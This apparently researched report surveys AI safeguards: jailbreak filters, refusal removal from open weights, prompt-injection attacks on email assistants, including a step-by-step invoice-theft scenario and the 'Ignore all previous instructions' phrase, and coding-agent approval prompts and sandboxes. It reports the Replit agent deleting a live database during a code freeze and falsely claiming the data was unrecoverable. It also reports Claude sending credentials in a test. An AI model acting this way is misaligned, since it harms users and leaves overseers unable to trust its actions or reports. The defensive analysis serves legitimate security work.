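Even if Anthropic doubled the cost of breaking Fable 5's filters, an attacker who could use Grok 4.5 for the same purpose would still pay about 58 dollars. But these totals combine different dangers. The experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse. The newer model would therefore seem like an improvement to someone concerned only with biological weapons, but not to someone concerned with explosives.

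Even a good result has limits, because the researchers left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be more powerful. If 1,000 such combinations, chosen at random, all fail, one can be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.3% work. But FAR.AI counts more than 100 million combinations, so hundreds of thousands could still work.

FAR.AI's minimal standard is appropriately modest. It requires a model to withstand common jailbreaks that are already known or easy to discover, using defenses that other developers have publicly described and deployed. Timm and colleagues say that a developer whose model fails has fallen behind the state of the art, though passing doesn't guarantee security. If every company met the standard, an attacker whose request was refused by one model could no longer easily get the same help from another.

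A filter on the best model can still protect the public for a time. If Fable 5 can offer help with weapons that no other model can, as Anthropic believes, the filter withholds that help until another capable model with weaker protection appears.

### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model privately. The classifiers that guard a hosted service are not part of the weights, so these users can run the model without them. The developer can't check users' identities, watch for suspicious questions or withdraw the model later.

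Refusal training stays in a model's weights when they are released, but users can undo it. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much dangerous capability it suppresses. They multiplied a model's accuracy on weapons-related questions by the share of dangerous requests it agreed to answer. The safety gap is the difference in this figure before and after someone removes the safeguards.

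If a model's score is its accuracy multiplied by the share of requests it agrees to, a model with 70% accuracy that agrees to 10% of requests scores 7%. If removing its refusals raises agreement to 90%, it scores 63%, a gap of 56 percentage points. A weaker model with 40% accuracy would go from 4% to 36%, a gap of 32 points. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this gap also grows with capability in real models, which ranged from 500 million to 405 billion parameters. An attacker can choose the version without refusals, so a developer who tests only the version with refusals intact is testing the wrong threat.

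Removing dangerous material before training differs from adding safeguards afterward because the model never learns the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text about biological threats out of the training data and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models knew much less about the subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been removed did not easily restore the knowledge, while safeguards added after training failed with less than a tenth as much.

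The models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore does much less to stop an attacker who has the right documents and needs help understanding them than one who relies on what the model learned in training. The models are also far smaller than the leading ones, which may be able to infer some of what their developers removed.

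The Chinese company Moonshot has tried the approach for hacking rather than biology, removing material on cyberattacks from the training of a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it later published. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept about five sixths of the improvement. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted the model to have. Knowledge of particular pathogens may be easier to separate from the rest of biology, but the laboratory skills needed to make a weapon are largely the same as those vaccine researchers use.

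## Prompt-injection filters in business applications

Weapons filters look for dangerous requests from users. In most business applications the users are honest, and the danger comes from the emails, web pages and shared files that the application reads for them. Companies often buy filters against this danger too.

### From the inbox to the loss

Suppose the email assistant can search an employee's mailbox and send mail. An attack of the kind that Microsoft (2025) describes would go like this:

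1. A stranger emails the employee a message containing a hidden instruction to forward last month's invoices.
2. The employee asks the assistant to summarize the day's mail.
3. The application fetches the messages, joins them to the employee's request and sends the combined text to the model.
4. The model follows the stranger's instruction and returns commands to find the invoices and mail them.
5. The application carries out the commands with the employee's permissions.

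A content filter usually inspects the text entering the model in step 3 and leaving it in step 4, but the company loses the invoices in step 5, when ordinary mail software sends them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns about this gap in *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*. If only the model has a guardrail, nothing checks the details an agent passes to a tool before the tool runs.

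AWS recommends adding checks before and after each tool call. Another content filter would be checking an email address and some invoices, which email assistants normally handle. A list of approved recipients would stop the message, and AWS suggests combining such fixed rules with filters.

A model without permission to send mail can still leak data. An injected instruction can make the model include an image in its answer, with the stolen data written into the image's web address. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends that address, including the data, to the attacker's server. Microsoft blocked this method in its own products after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported it.

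### What the filters look for

A filter for hateful or dangerous content classifies text by its meaning, but an injection is dangerous because of who wrote it. "Forward last month's invoices to this address" is a legitimate request if the employee types it and an attack if a stranger hides it in an email. Microsoft's *Prompt shields content filtering* gives an equally mild example, a document with an instruction to post on the company blog that the company's security has been breached.

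Filters for "prompt attacks" can also miss hidden instructions, because many look for attacks by the user. In Azure's default settings for text models, Microsoft lists a filter for jailbreaks in the user's prompt but none for attacks in documents. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as user prompts and tells developers to put tags around the user's words. The filter checks only tagged text, so without tags it doesn't check for prompt attacks at all. If a developer tags an employee's question but not a stranger's email, the filter won't check the email. Elsewhere, AWS calls content retrieved from outside "the most commonly missed surface".

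Prompt Shields has a separate detector for documents, which does address the threat of outsiders planting instructions in content the assistant reads. Detecting these attacks is hard because business email is full of ordinary instructions. "Please send the signed contract to our lawyer by Friday" is probably meant for the employee, but an assistant could act on it too. Making the detector lenient enough to avoid blocking mail that people need will also let some attacks through.

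Developers can also help the model tell the two kinds of text apart. Microsoft's method, spotlighting, marks outside text, for example by putting a special character between words or by encoding the whole document. The developer then tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. This makes attacks less likely to succeed, but the model can still make mistakes. Spotlighting also lengthens the input, and it is off by default in the version of the service that Microsoft describes.

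Neither method creates a firm boundary between instructions and data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Developers can prevent it by sending their own command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. But a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix of this kind, and advises companies that can't tolerate the remaining risk not to use a language model for the task.

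Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) compare prompt injection to attacks on a computer's memory, where programs also confuse data with code, in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* Decades of patches for unsafe programming languages had little success, and the lasting remedy was to use languages that rule out such errors. They note that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode developers' instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. After that phrase was fixed, attackers could still try other wordings.

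### Which defense stopped which attack

Companies usually combine several defenses and test them together, so a good score doesn't show which defense was responsible. In May 2026, Maiorano tried to separate their effects by testing four small imitation chatbots. The first had no defenses. The second refused any request that matched one of eight text patterns typical of jailbreaks. The third had only "budget controls", which capped the length of answers, allowed a single model and accepted at most five requests per second from one IP address. The fourth combined the pattern filter and budget controls with a login for the list of tools and a scrubber that removed credentials and personal data.

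An automated scanner then sent each chatbot the same 17 probes. It tried many of them in several places and counted each sign of a weakness as a finding, so one probe could produce several.

| Weakness | Probes | No defenses | Refusals only | Budget controls only | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive data | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
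| Leak of the developer's instructions | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

Budget controls appear to be the best single defense largely because of how the test was run. Maiorano had included the scrubber to prevent disclosure of sensitive data, yet disclosure findings had already fallen to zero on the chatbot with budget controls and no scrubber. The disclosure probes needed several requests in a row, and the rate limit cut them off before anything leaked. It also stopped the jailbreak probes, because the scanner sent everything from one address in quick succession.

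An attacker could get around the rate limit by waiting. In a separate test with more prompts, the chatbot with budget controls seemed to block at least 98% of them, but it blocked none once Maiorano added a 0.3-second pause between requests. A company that relied on the original result might later raise the rate limit for its best customers and reopen the leak without noticing. The result also doesn't show how well the scrubber works, because the full stack had the same rate limit.

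The finding that only the full stack prevents excessive agency needs a similar correction. The probes checked whether an outsider could reach the list of tools without logging in, and only the full stack required a login. The login alone might have been enough to block the probes, but no chatbot had a login without the other defenses.

Maiorano also tested whether the refusal patterns still worked when prompts were reworded. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote five new versions of each of 60 other prompts. The patterns blocked 20% of the original jailbreaks and 5% of the reworded ones. For attempts to extract the developer's instructions, blocking fell from 25% to zero, but the sample was very small, and the 25% represents two of eight original prompts. The 20% is more worrying than either drop, because the same patterns had eliminated every jailbreak finding in the 17-probe test, yet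 they missed most of these other jailbreaks even before the rewording.

The four chatbots are stubs, simple programs that imitate an application's responses without a language model behind them. They gave identical results in all ten runs, which a real model often would not. For the rewording test, Maiorano also put Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the full set of defenses and measured the same blocking rates. But the test counted a refusal only if it contained a set phrase or an error code, so it would have missed any refusal that Gemini worded differently.

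OWASP's prompt injection category includes instructions hidden in documents, but all six of the study's jailbreak probes were messages from a user. Its zero findings in that category are therefore no evidence about instructions hidden in an invoice or email from a stranger.

### Two hundred attempts

Suppose a better detector catches 99% of hidden instructions. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 of them has about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^200). With 69 attempts, the chance is about 50%. The attacker can spread the attempts over 200 employees and needs only one of them to have access to the invoices.

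A filter that caught 99.9% of attempts instead would lower the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts to about 18%, but 2,000 attempts would bring it back to 86%. Email costs so little that an attacker may be willing to send ten times as many.

The attempts are unlikely to be fully independent. Sending the same message 200 times may produce the same result each time, so the attacker has to vary it. Once a wording works, it may keep working, and the 1% no longer applies. The model must also obey the instruction after it gets past the detector. If the model obeys only a fifth of the instructions that reach it, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts falls to about 33%.

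The calculation also assumes that nobody responds to the alarms. Two hundred attempts would trigger about 198 alarms. If the security team blocked the attacker after ten attempts, the chance that one had already got through would be under 10%. An attacker with many email addresses is harder to block, but the security team could still search for similar messages and warn their recipients.

The 99% figure usually comes from tests on a fixed set of old attacks, often written to fool other systems. Schulhoff reports in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that in research he took part in, attackers who were allowed to adapt to each defense broke every one tested.

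### Limiting what an injection can do

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defenses, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Detectors and spotlighting are probabilistic. The deterministic defenses mostly restrict what the assistant can do after an injection has succeeded.

**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, so that a successful injection can't use any others. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests asking what is the most serious action an agent could complete before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. The question applies to an agent's own mistakes as well as to injections. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and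 the amount are within its limits, but nobody authorized it to enter into a contract.

The assistant can't help with anything outside its permissions. Broad permissions also weaken the guarantee, because an assistant that may send mail to anyone can send the invoices to anyone. A stricter rule, which David C quotes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. After reading a stranger's email, the assistant could do only what the stranger could do. That protects the mailbox, but the assistant could no longer look up an old order to answer a new customer.

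**CaMeL**, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, keeps more of the assistant's usefulness by separating commands from untrusted data. If the employee asks the assistant to find today's operational emails and forward them to the chief of staff, one model receives only this request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the emails but has no access to tools. Ordinary software runs the program, labels every piece of data with its source, and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. The recipient's address comes from the employee's request, so a hidden instruction in an email can't replace it with the attacker's.

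If the policies are correct and the user is honest, untrusted text is guaranteed not to add steps to the plan or send data where the policies forbid it. This guarantee doesn't cover everything the attacker might influence. For example, the stranger could still write an email that makes the second model classify it as operational, and the chief of staff would receive it.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out other gaps. A summary might repeat a hidden instruction to an employee, who then carries it out. Data can also leak indirectly. If a program fetches a web page once for every unit of a secret number, whoever runs the website can learn the number by counting the visits.

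CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that handle untrusted data, according to Tallam and Miller. Unprotected agents fail some of the tasks too, so CaMeL's protections don't account for all of its failures. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable and says it stopped nearly all the injections. Running two models adds delay and expense, and somebody has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, which is a lot of work for a company with hundreds of them. CaMeL is also poorly suited to requests like "do whatever this customer asks", because the plan would have to depend on the untrusted email.

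**The Agents Rule of Two** is much simpler to apply. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties: an agent can process untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent may have any two of them in one session. If it needs all three, it must not run without supervision, for instance by a person who approves its actions. The invoice theft requires all three, so removing any one of them should prevent it:

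| What the assistant gives up | How it would then work | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | An attacker takes over a trusted sender's account |
| Private data | It runs without access to the real mailbox | It can still send spam, and is of little use for managing mail |
| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each message | It sends colleagues a harmful link, or the person approves carelessly |

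Meta says the rule reduces the severity of attacks deterministically. For the invoice theft, that claim is fair if the company enforces the restriction in software. The guarantee is weaker when it depends on a person, who may approve a message without reading it. Meta also says the rule doesn't replace least privilege or cover less serious results of injection, such as false information in an answer.

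For some businesses, false information is the main danger. In an example from David C, a recruiter uses a language model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model can do harm just by giving a bad candidate a good score. A score is the kind of output the recruiter wanted, so the model doesn't need to send anything or open a forbidden file. Permissions can't prevent this, and neither can CaMeL if the recruiter acts on the score. A detector or a person who reads the CV might.

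### Are the filters worth buying?

Schulhoff, who ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected over 600,000 attacks on language models, thinks companies should mostly stop buying guardrails against prompt injection and jailbreaks. In the typical sale Schulhoff describes, a vendor runs an automated attack tool against a company's model and finds alarming failures, as such tools always do. The vendor then sells the company a guardrail that supposedly catches nearly all of these attacks. The company becomes overconfident, although the vendor's own tool could break the guardrail too.

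According to Schulhoff, most customers don't need this protection. A chatbot that only answers questions about a company can't leak data it doesn't have, and someone who wants it to write something offensive could get the same text from another chatbot. The risk is more serious with agents like the email assistant, for which Schulhoff recommends ordinary security measures such as strict permissions. He also recommended CaMeL for some tasks but said it would fail when an assistant had to both read and send mail. In February 2026 he added a correction, saying that he had misdescribed CaMeL and that the attack doesn't work against it. The correction strengthens his case because CaMeL, the alternative to guardrails, looks better than he had thought.

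Some of Schulhoff's other arguments are weaker. He points out that the number of possible prompts has a million zeros, so a guardrail that stops 99% of them still leaves an astronomical number. But nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, and a guardrail's value depends on how long an attacker needs to find one that works. He also reports that guardrails did not discourage people in live attack challenges, even when they took longer to break. But the participants had come to break guardrails and risked nothing by failing. A criminal who sends the same email to thousands of companies may move on to one without a filter. Schulhoff also has a commercial interest in the subject, since he sells security courses and attack testing done by people.

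The strongest argument for filters is that they stop attacks that take little effort and warn the company about those that take more. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an injection, so a company that monitors failed attempts may catch them early. Microsoft sends alerts from Prompt Shields to the same system that security teams use for other attacks, so they can connect a suspicious email with a strange login an hour later. Schulhoff himself considers this kind of monitoring very useful.

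A filter sold on those terms is reasonable if someone reads the alerts. David C advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to look for sellers who can explain how theirs reduces the risk. The managers with the email assistant should also set the assistant's permissions as if the filter didn't exist. If they let it send mail to any address because the filter caught 99% of attacks in a test, they give the stranger the one permission needed for the theft.

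## Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents usually have more freedom than the email assistant. Many run on a programmer's computer with the programmer's permissions, so they can delete files, install software and contact other machines. The usual safeguard is a prompt that asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. This is claimed to protect against any harmful action, whether the agent makes a mistake or follows an instruction that an outsider has hidden in a file.

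### What the prompt leaves out

A typical prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the exact command that needs approval, such as "npm test", which runs the software's tests, and a few words about its purpose. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can approve the command once, approve it and all later commands that start the same way, hand such decisions to an automatic reviewer, or refuse.

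Users often can't tell much about a command's effects by reading it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. To judge it, the user would need to know which files it will change and whether it will send anything elsewhere. It would also help to know whether the user can undo any damage, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests adding this information to prompts.

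A clear approval request can still be harmful because of what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so even a careful reader would probably approve.

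The user also needs some expertise to judge what to approve. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes approval as workable in Claude Code only because the average user is a developer who can read shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). For Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, Anthropic instead confined the agent's code to a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with access to only the folders the user selects.

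Many actions never produce a prompt. Claude Code reads files without asking, and users can add standing rules that approve whole groups of commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all prompts.

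### Do people read the prompts?

Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of prompts, and the company put the figure at 97% in August 2026. These rates don't prove that people weren't reading the prompts, because if 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will also approve 97 of them.

To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention with each request, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been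 the ones who clicked fastest.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But many real dangers are harder to recognize than a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing the prompts, so it had an interest in a low catch rate. Even if working programmers caught three times as many such commands, they would miss more than half.

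Research on human behavior from before coding agents existed also gives reason for doubt. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few people noticed or understood the permissions an app requested during installation. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to accept a consent box without much thought if it looks familiar. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of browser warnings is more encouraging because it found that a warning's design strongly affects whether it works.

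An approval prompt protects against a harmful action only if the user reads the request and can recognize the harm from it. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of these, and the prompt gave too little information in 31 (some reports involved both).

### One harmful request in 5,000

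Suppose a coding agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and one request in 5,000 is harmful. The first number is realistic for a heavy user, since Anthropic says its users face "dozens or hundreds" of these decisions a day, but the second is only an illustration. At these rates, the user would see a harmful request about once every 25 working days, or ten times in a year of 250 working days. A user who catches 5% of them, like the testers late in their sessions, would approve nine or all ten.

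Reading approval prompts more carefully takes time. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16 seconds to answer a conventional prompt and 33 seconds to answer one with a fuller explanation. At 200 prompts a day, the conventional prompts would take about 54 minutes and the fuller ones about 110 minutes. Few programmers could spend nearly two hours a day reviewing mostly harmless commands to catch one bad command a month.

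### The deleted database

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been building an app with the agent for nine days. SaaStr says the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

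Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin the data was impossible to restore. Lemkin recovered it anyway. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

This was an accident. No outsider had tricked the agent or wanted the data gone, so a filter for hidden instructions would have found nothing. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and no software enforced it. An approval prompt might have helped, but SaaStr hadn't realized that the app used one database for both testing and live data, so a request to clear what looked like test data could have seemed harmless.

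Replit responded by separating the two databases and restricting the agent to the test version by default, so the same mistake would destroy only test data. This protection doesn't depend on why the agent issues the command, so it also limits what an attacker could do through the agent.

Accidents outnumber attacks in the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. The model took a wrong action in 130 of them and followed injected instructions in 21. But people are more likely to notice and report a deleted folder than a stolen password, so the true share of attacks may be higher.

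### Sandboxes, undo and narrow credentials

Other safeguards limit the damage even when nobody reads a prompt:

| Safeguard | Accidents it addresses | Attacks it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Mistakes the user recognizes | Malicious actions the user recognizes | The user is tired or can't tell what a command does |
| Sandbox | Damage outside the permitted folders | Changes to system files, and sending data to unapproved servers | The agent damages files it may edit, or data leaves through an approved service |
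| Reversible actions | Deleted or overwritten files | Tampering with files | The agent leaks a secret |
| Narrow credentials | Changes to systems the agent has no rights to | Theft or damage on those same systems | The agent misuses the rights it does have |

A **sandbox** restricts which files and servers a program can reach, and the operating system enforces the limits. In October 2025, Anthropic added one to Claude Code that lets the agent change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved servers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that both limits are necessary, since an agent with free network access could send out login keys, and one with free access to files could escape the sandbox. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also runs in a sandbox, with network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

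In internal testing, Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure does not measure safety. In the earlier example, that reduction would leave 32 prompts a day. If these still included every harmful request, one prompt in 800 would be harmful instead of one in 5,000, and the user would have more time to review each prompt. But some harmful actions, such as deleting the project's own files, would now happen inside the sandbox without a prompt.

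Sandboxes can also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that stopped programmers from testing or building their software. Many products then offer to run the blocked command outside the sandbox, which brings back the approval prompt and encourages some users to turn the sandbox off.

**Reversible actions** let the user decide after seeing the result. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. In the public reports, 40% of cases with a known outcome involved data that nobody could fully recover. Holding changes for review would have prevented many of the losses in those reports, but it can't help once a password has leaked.

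Narrow credentials limit an agent's logins and keys to the access its task requires. They matter most when the user has been deceived, because an approval prompt then relies on the deceived person's judgment. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to paste in instructions that included sending cloud login details to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. The instructions looked authorized because they came from the user. Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defense was to keep the login details out of the agent's reach and block the outgoing connection.

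These limits can also have gaps. Anthropic's sandbox for Cowork let the agent contact Anthropic's own servers, a connection the product needs in order to work. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account through this connection. Anthropic fixed the problem by rejecting requests that don't carry the user's own session key.

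### A model as the reviewer

Since August 14, 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier instead of the user reviews risky actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval.

The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the study with testers, or 89%. It did less well on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. Anthropic says auto mode does not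 replace careful human review of critical systems.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

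OpenAI has a similar feature, Auto-review, which judges requests to act outside Codex's sandbox. OpenAI says that with Auto-review, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives. As with human approval, one can infer little about safety from that percentage without knowing how many of the requests were harmful.

Automatic review also takes some control away from the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, found that users often have to choose between constant prompts and a reviewer they can barely influence.

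### When approval can work

Defenders of approval prompts can reply that today's prompts are at fault, and that people would decide well if an agent asked rarely and explained itself. Hossain and colleagues provide some support for the second half of this reply. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, gave each group a different kind of prompt, and had each person judge six harmful and six harmless requests from a simulated agent.

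| What the prompt contained | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to explain the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

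Better information seems to have helped a great deal, but the further benefit from rearranging the facts could be due to chance. Participants with the best prompt still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, even though half of the requests they saw were harmful. Because that share is so high, the experiment is a fair test of a product that asks only about doubtful actions, but a poor guide to how people behave when one request in 5,000 is harmful.

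Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group judged every action and blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked about 40% of the excessive actions. Most had set their rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm a flight as excessive, and nearly everyone allowed it.

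People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Many probably reject a plan because they want the software built differently, not because it is dangerous, but they must have read it. However, approving a plan can't catch a mistake the agent makes while carrying it out.

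Approval also assigns responsibility. Someone with the right authority has to decide whether to sign a contract or change a live database, and an approval record shows who did. This is a good reason to have a person decide on such actions, even if an automatic reviewer would catch more errors. But the record is weak grounds for blaming a programmer who approved the 180th request of the day. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a company that treats every click as informed consent would hold people responsible for decisions they had no real chance to make.

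## Crisis responses in consumer chatbots

Companies say their chatbots protect users at risk of suicide by recognizing distress and pointing them to help. This threat involves no attacker, since the harm can come from what the chatbot writes or from its failure to respond when something is clearly wrong.

### How the safeguards work

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes several layers of safeguards in ChatGPT. Since early 2023, the company has trained its models to refuse instructions for self-harm and to respond with empathy. If someone expresses suicidal intent, the model should also suggest professional help, such as the 988 hotline in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Classifiers block answers that break the rules, with stricter limits for minors and people who aren't logged in. In very long sessions, ChatGPT suggests taking a break.

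In September 2025, OpenAI said it was beginning to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which it says apply safety rules more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). It also planned to add parental controls and let users name a trusted contact.

Most of these layers depend on software recognizing danger in what the user writes. OpenAI admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through content they should have blocked. Parental controls don't depend on this in the same way, but they help only teenagers whose parents know about the account and set up the controls.

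### The usual test

For years, OpenAI's standard safety test consisted of requests for forbidden content, much like the recognizably harmful requests used to test coding models, and a grading model checked whether the answers were unsafe. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that recent models score almost perfectly on this test, so it no longer gives a useful signal. The company has added a harder test, Production Benchmarks, which uses multi-turn conversations.

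GPT-4o, the model at issue in the first major lawsuit, scored much lower on the harder test than on the standard one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it scored 100% on self-harm in the standard test. In the harder one, it scored 84.9% when users expressed intent and 73.5% when they asked for instructions.

Length may explain only part of the drop, because OpenAI deliberately filled the new test with difficult cases. In *DistressBench* (2026), a set of crisis-support tests, models scored 0.742 on single-message tasks and 0.685 on longer ones, but the longer tasks may also be harder for reasons other than length. The researchers asked clinicians to judge each turn to see whether answers got worse as a conversation went on, but withdrew that analysis because the clinicians agreed with each other barely more often than chance.

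Both of OpenAI's tests check that the model doesn't write something forbidden. A chatbot that helps a student with an essay but ignores the student's remarks about not eating or sleeping would pass both.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. No court has yet ruled on their allegations about what happened, which appear in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*.

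According to the complaint, Adam started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. Within months he was telling it that he felt lonely and anxious and that life seemed meaningless. By March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day with it. His parents allege that it became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family and eventually gave him information about methods of suicide.

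The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked the danger but never ended a conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that those systems had identified 377 messages as self-harm content. According to the complaint, the last image Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, despite months of conversations about suicide. A classifier that judges each image or message separately could make this mistake.

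OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its answer to the court, it said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

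Much of both accounts could be true. If ChatGPT recommended help more than 100 times, the referral mechanism worked as designed, but the user kept talking to the chatbot. The number of referrals doesn't show whether the answers in between were safe.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published the description of its safeguards and acknowledged that they work more reliably in short exchanges. In long ones, it wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." For example, ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates the safeguards many messages later. The parents call this an admission that OpenAI had hidden a known flaw. The statement shows that OpenAI knew of the problem by August 2025, but not when it found out or whether the problem affected Adam's conversations.

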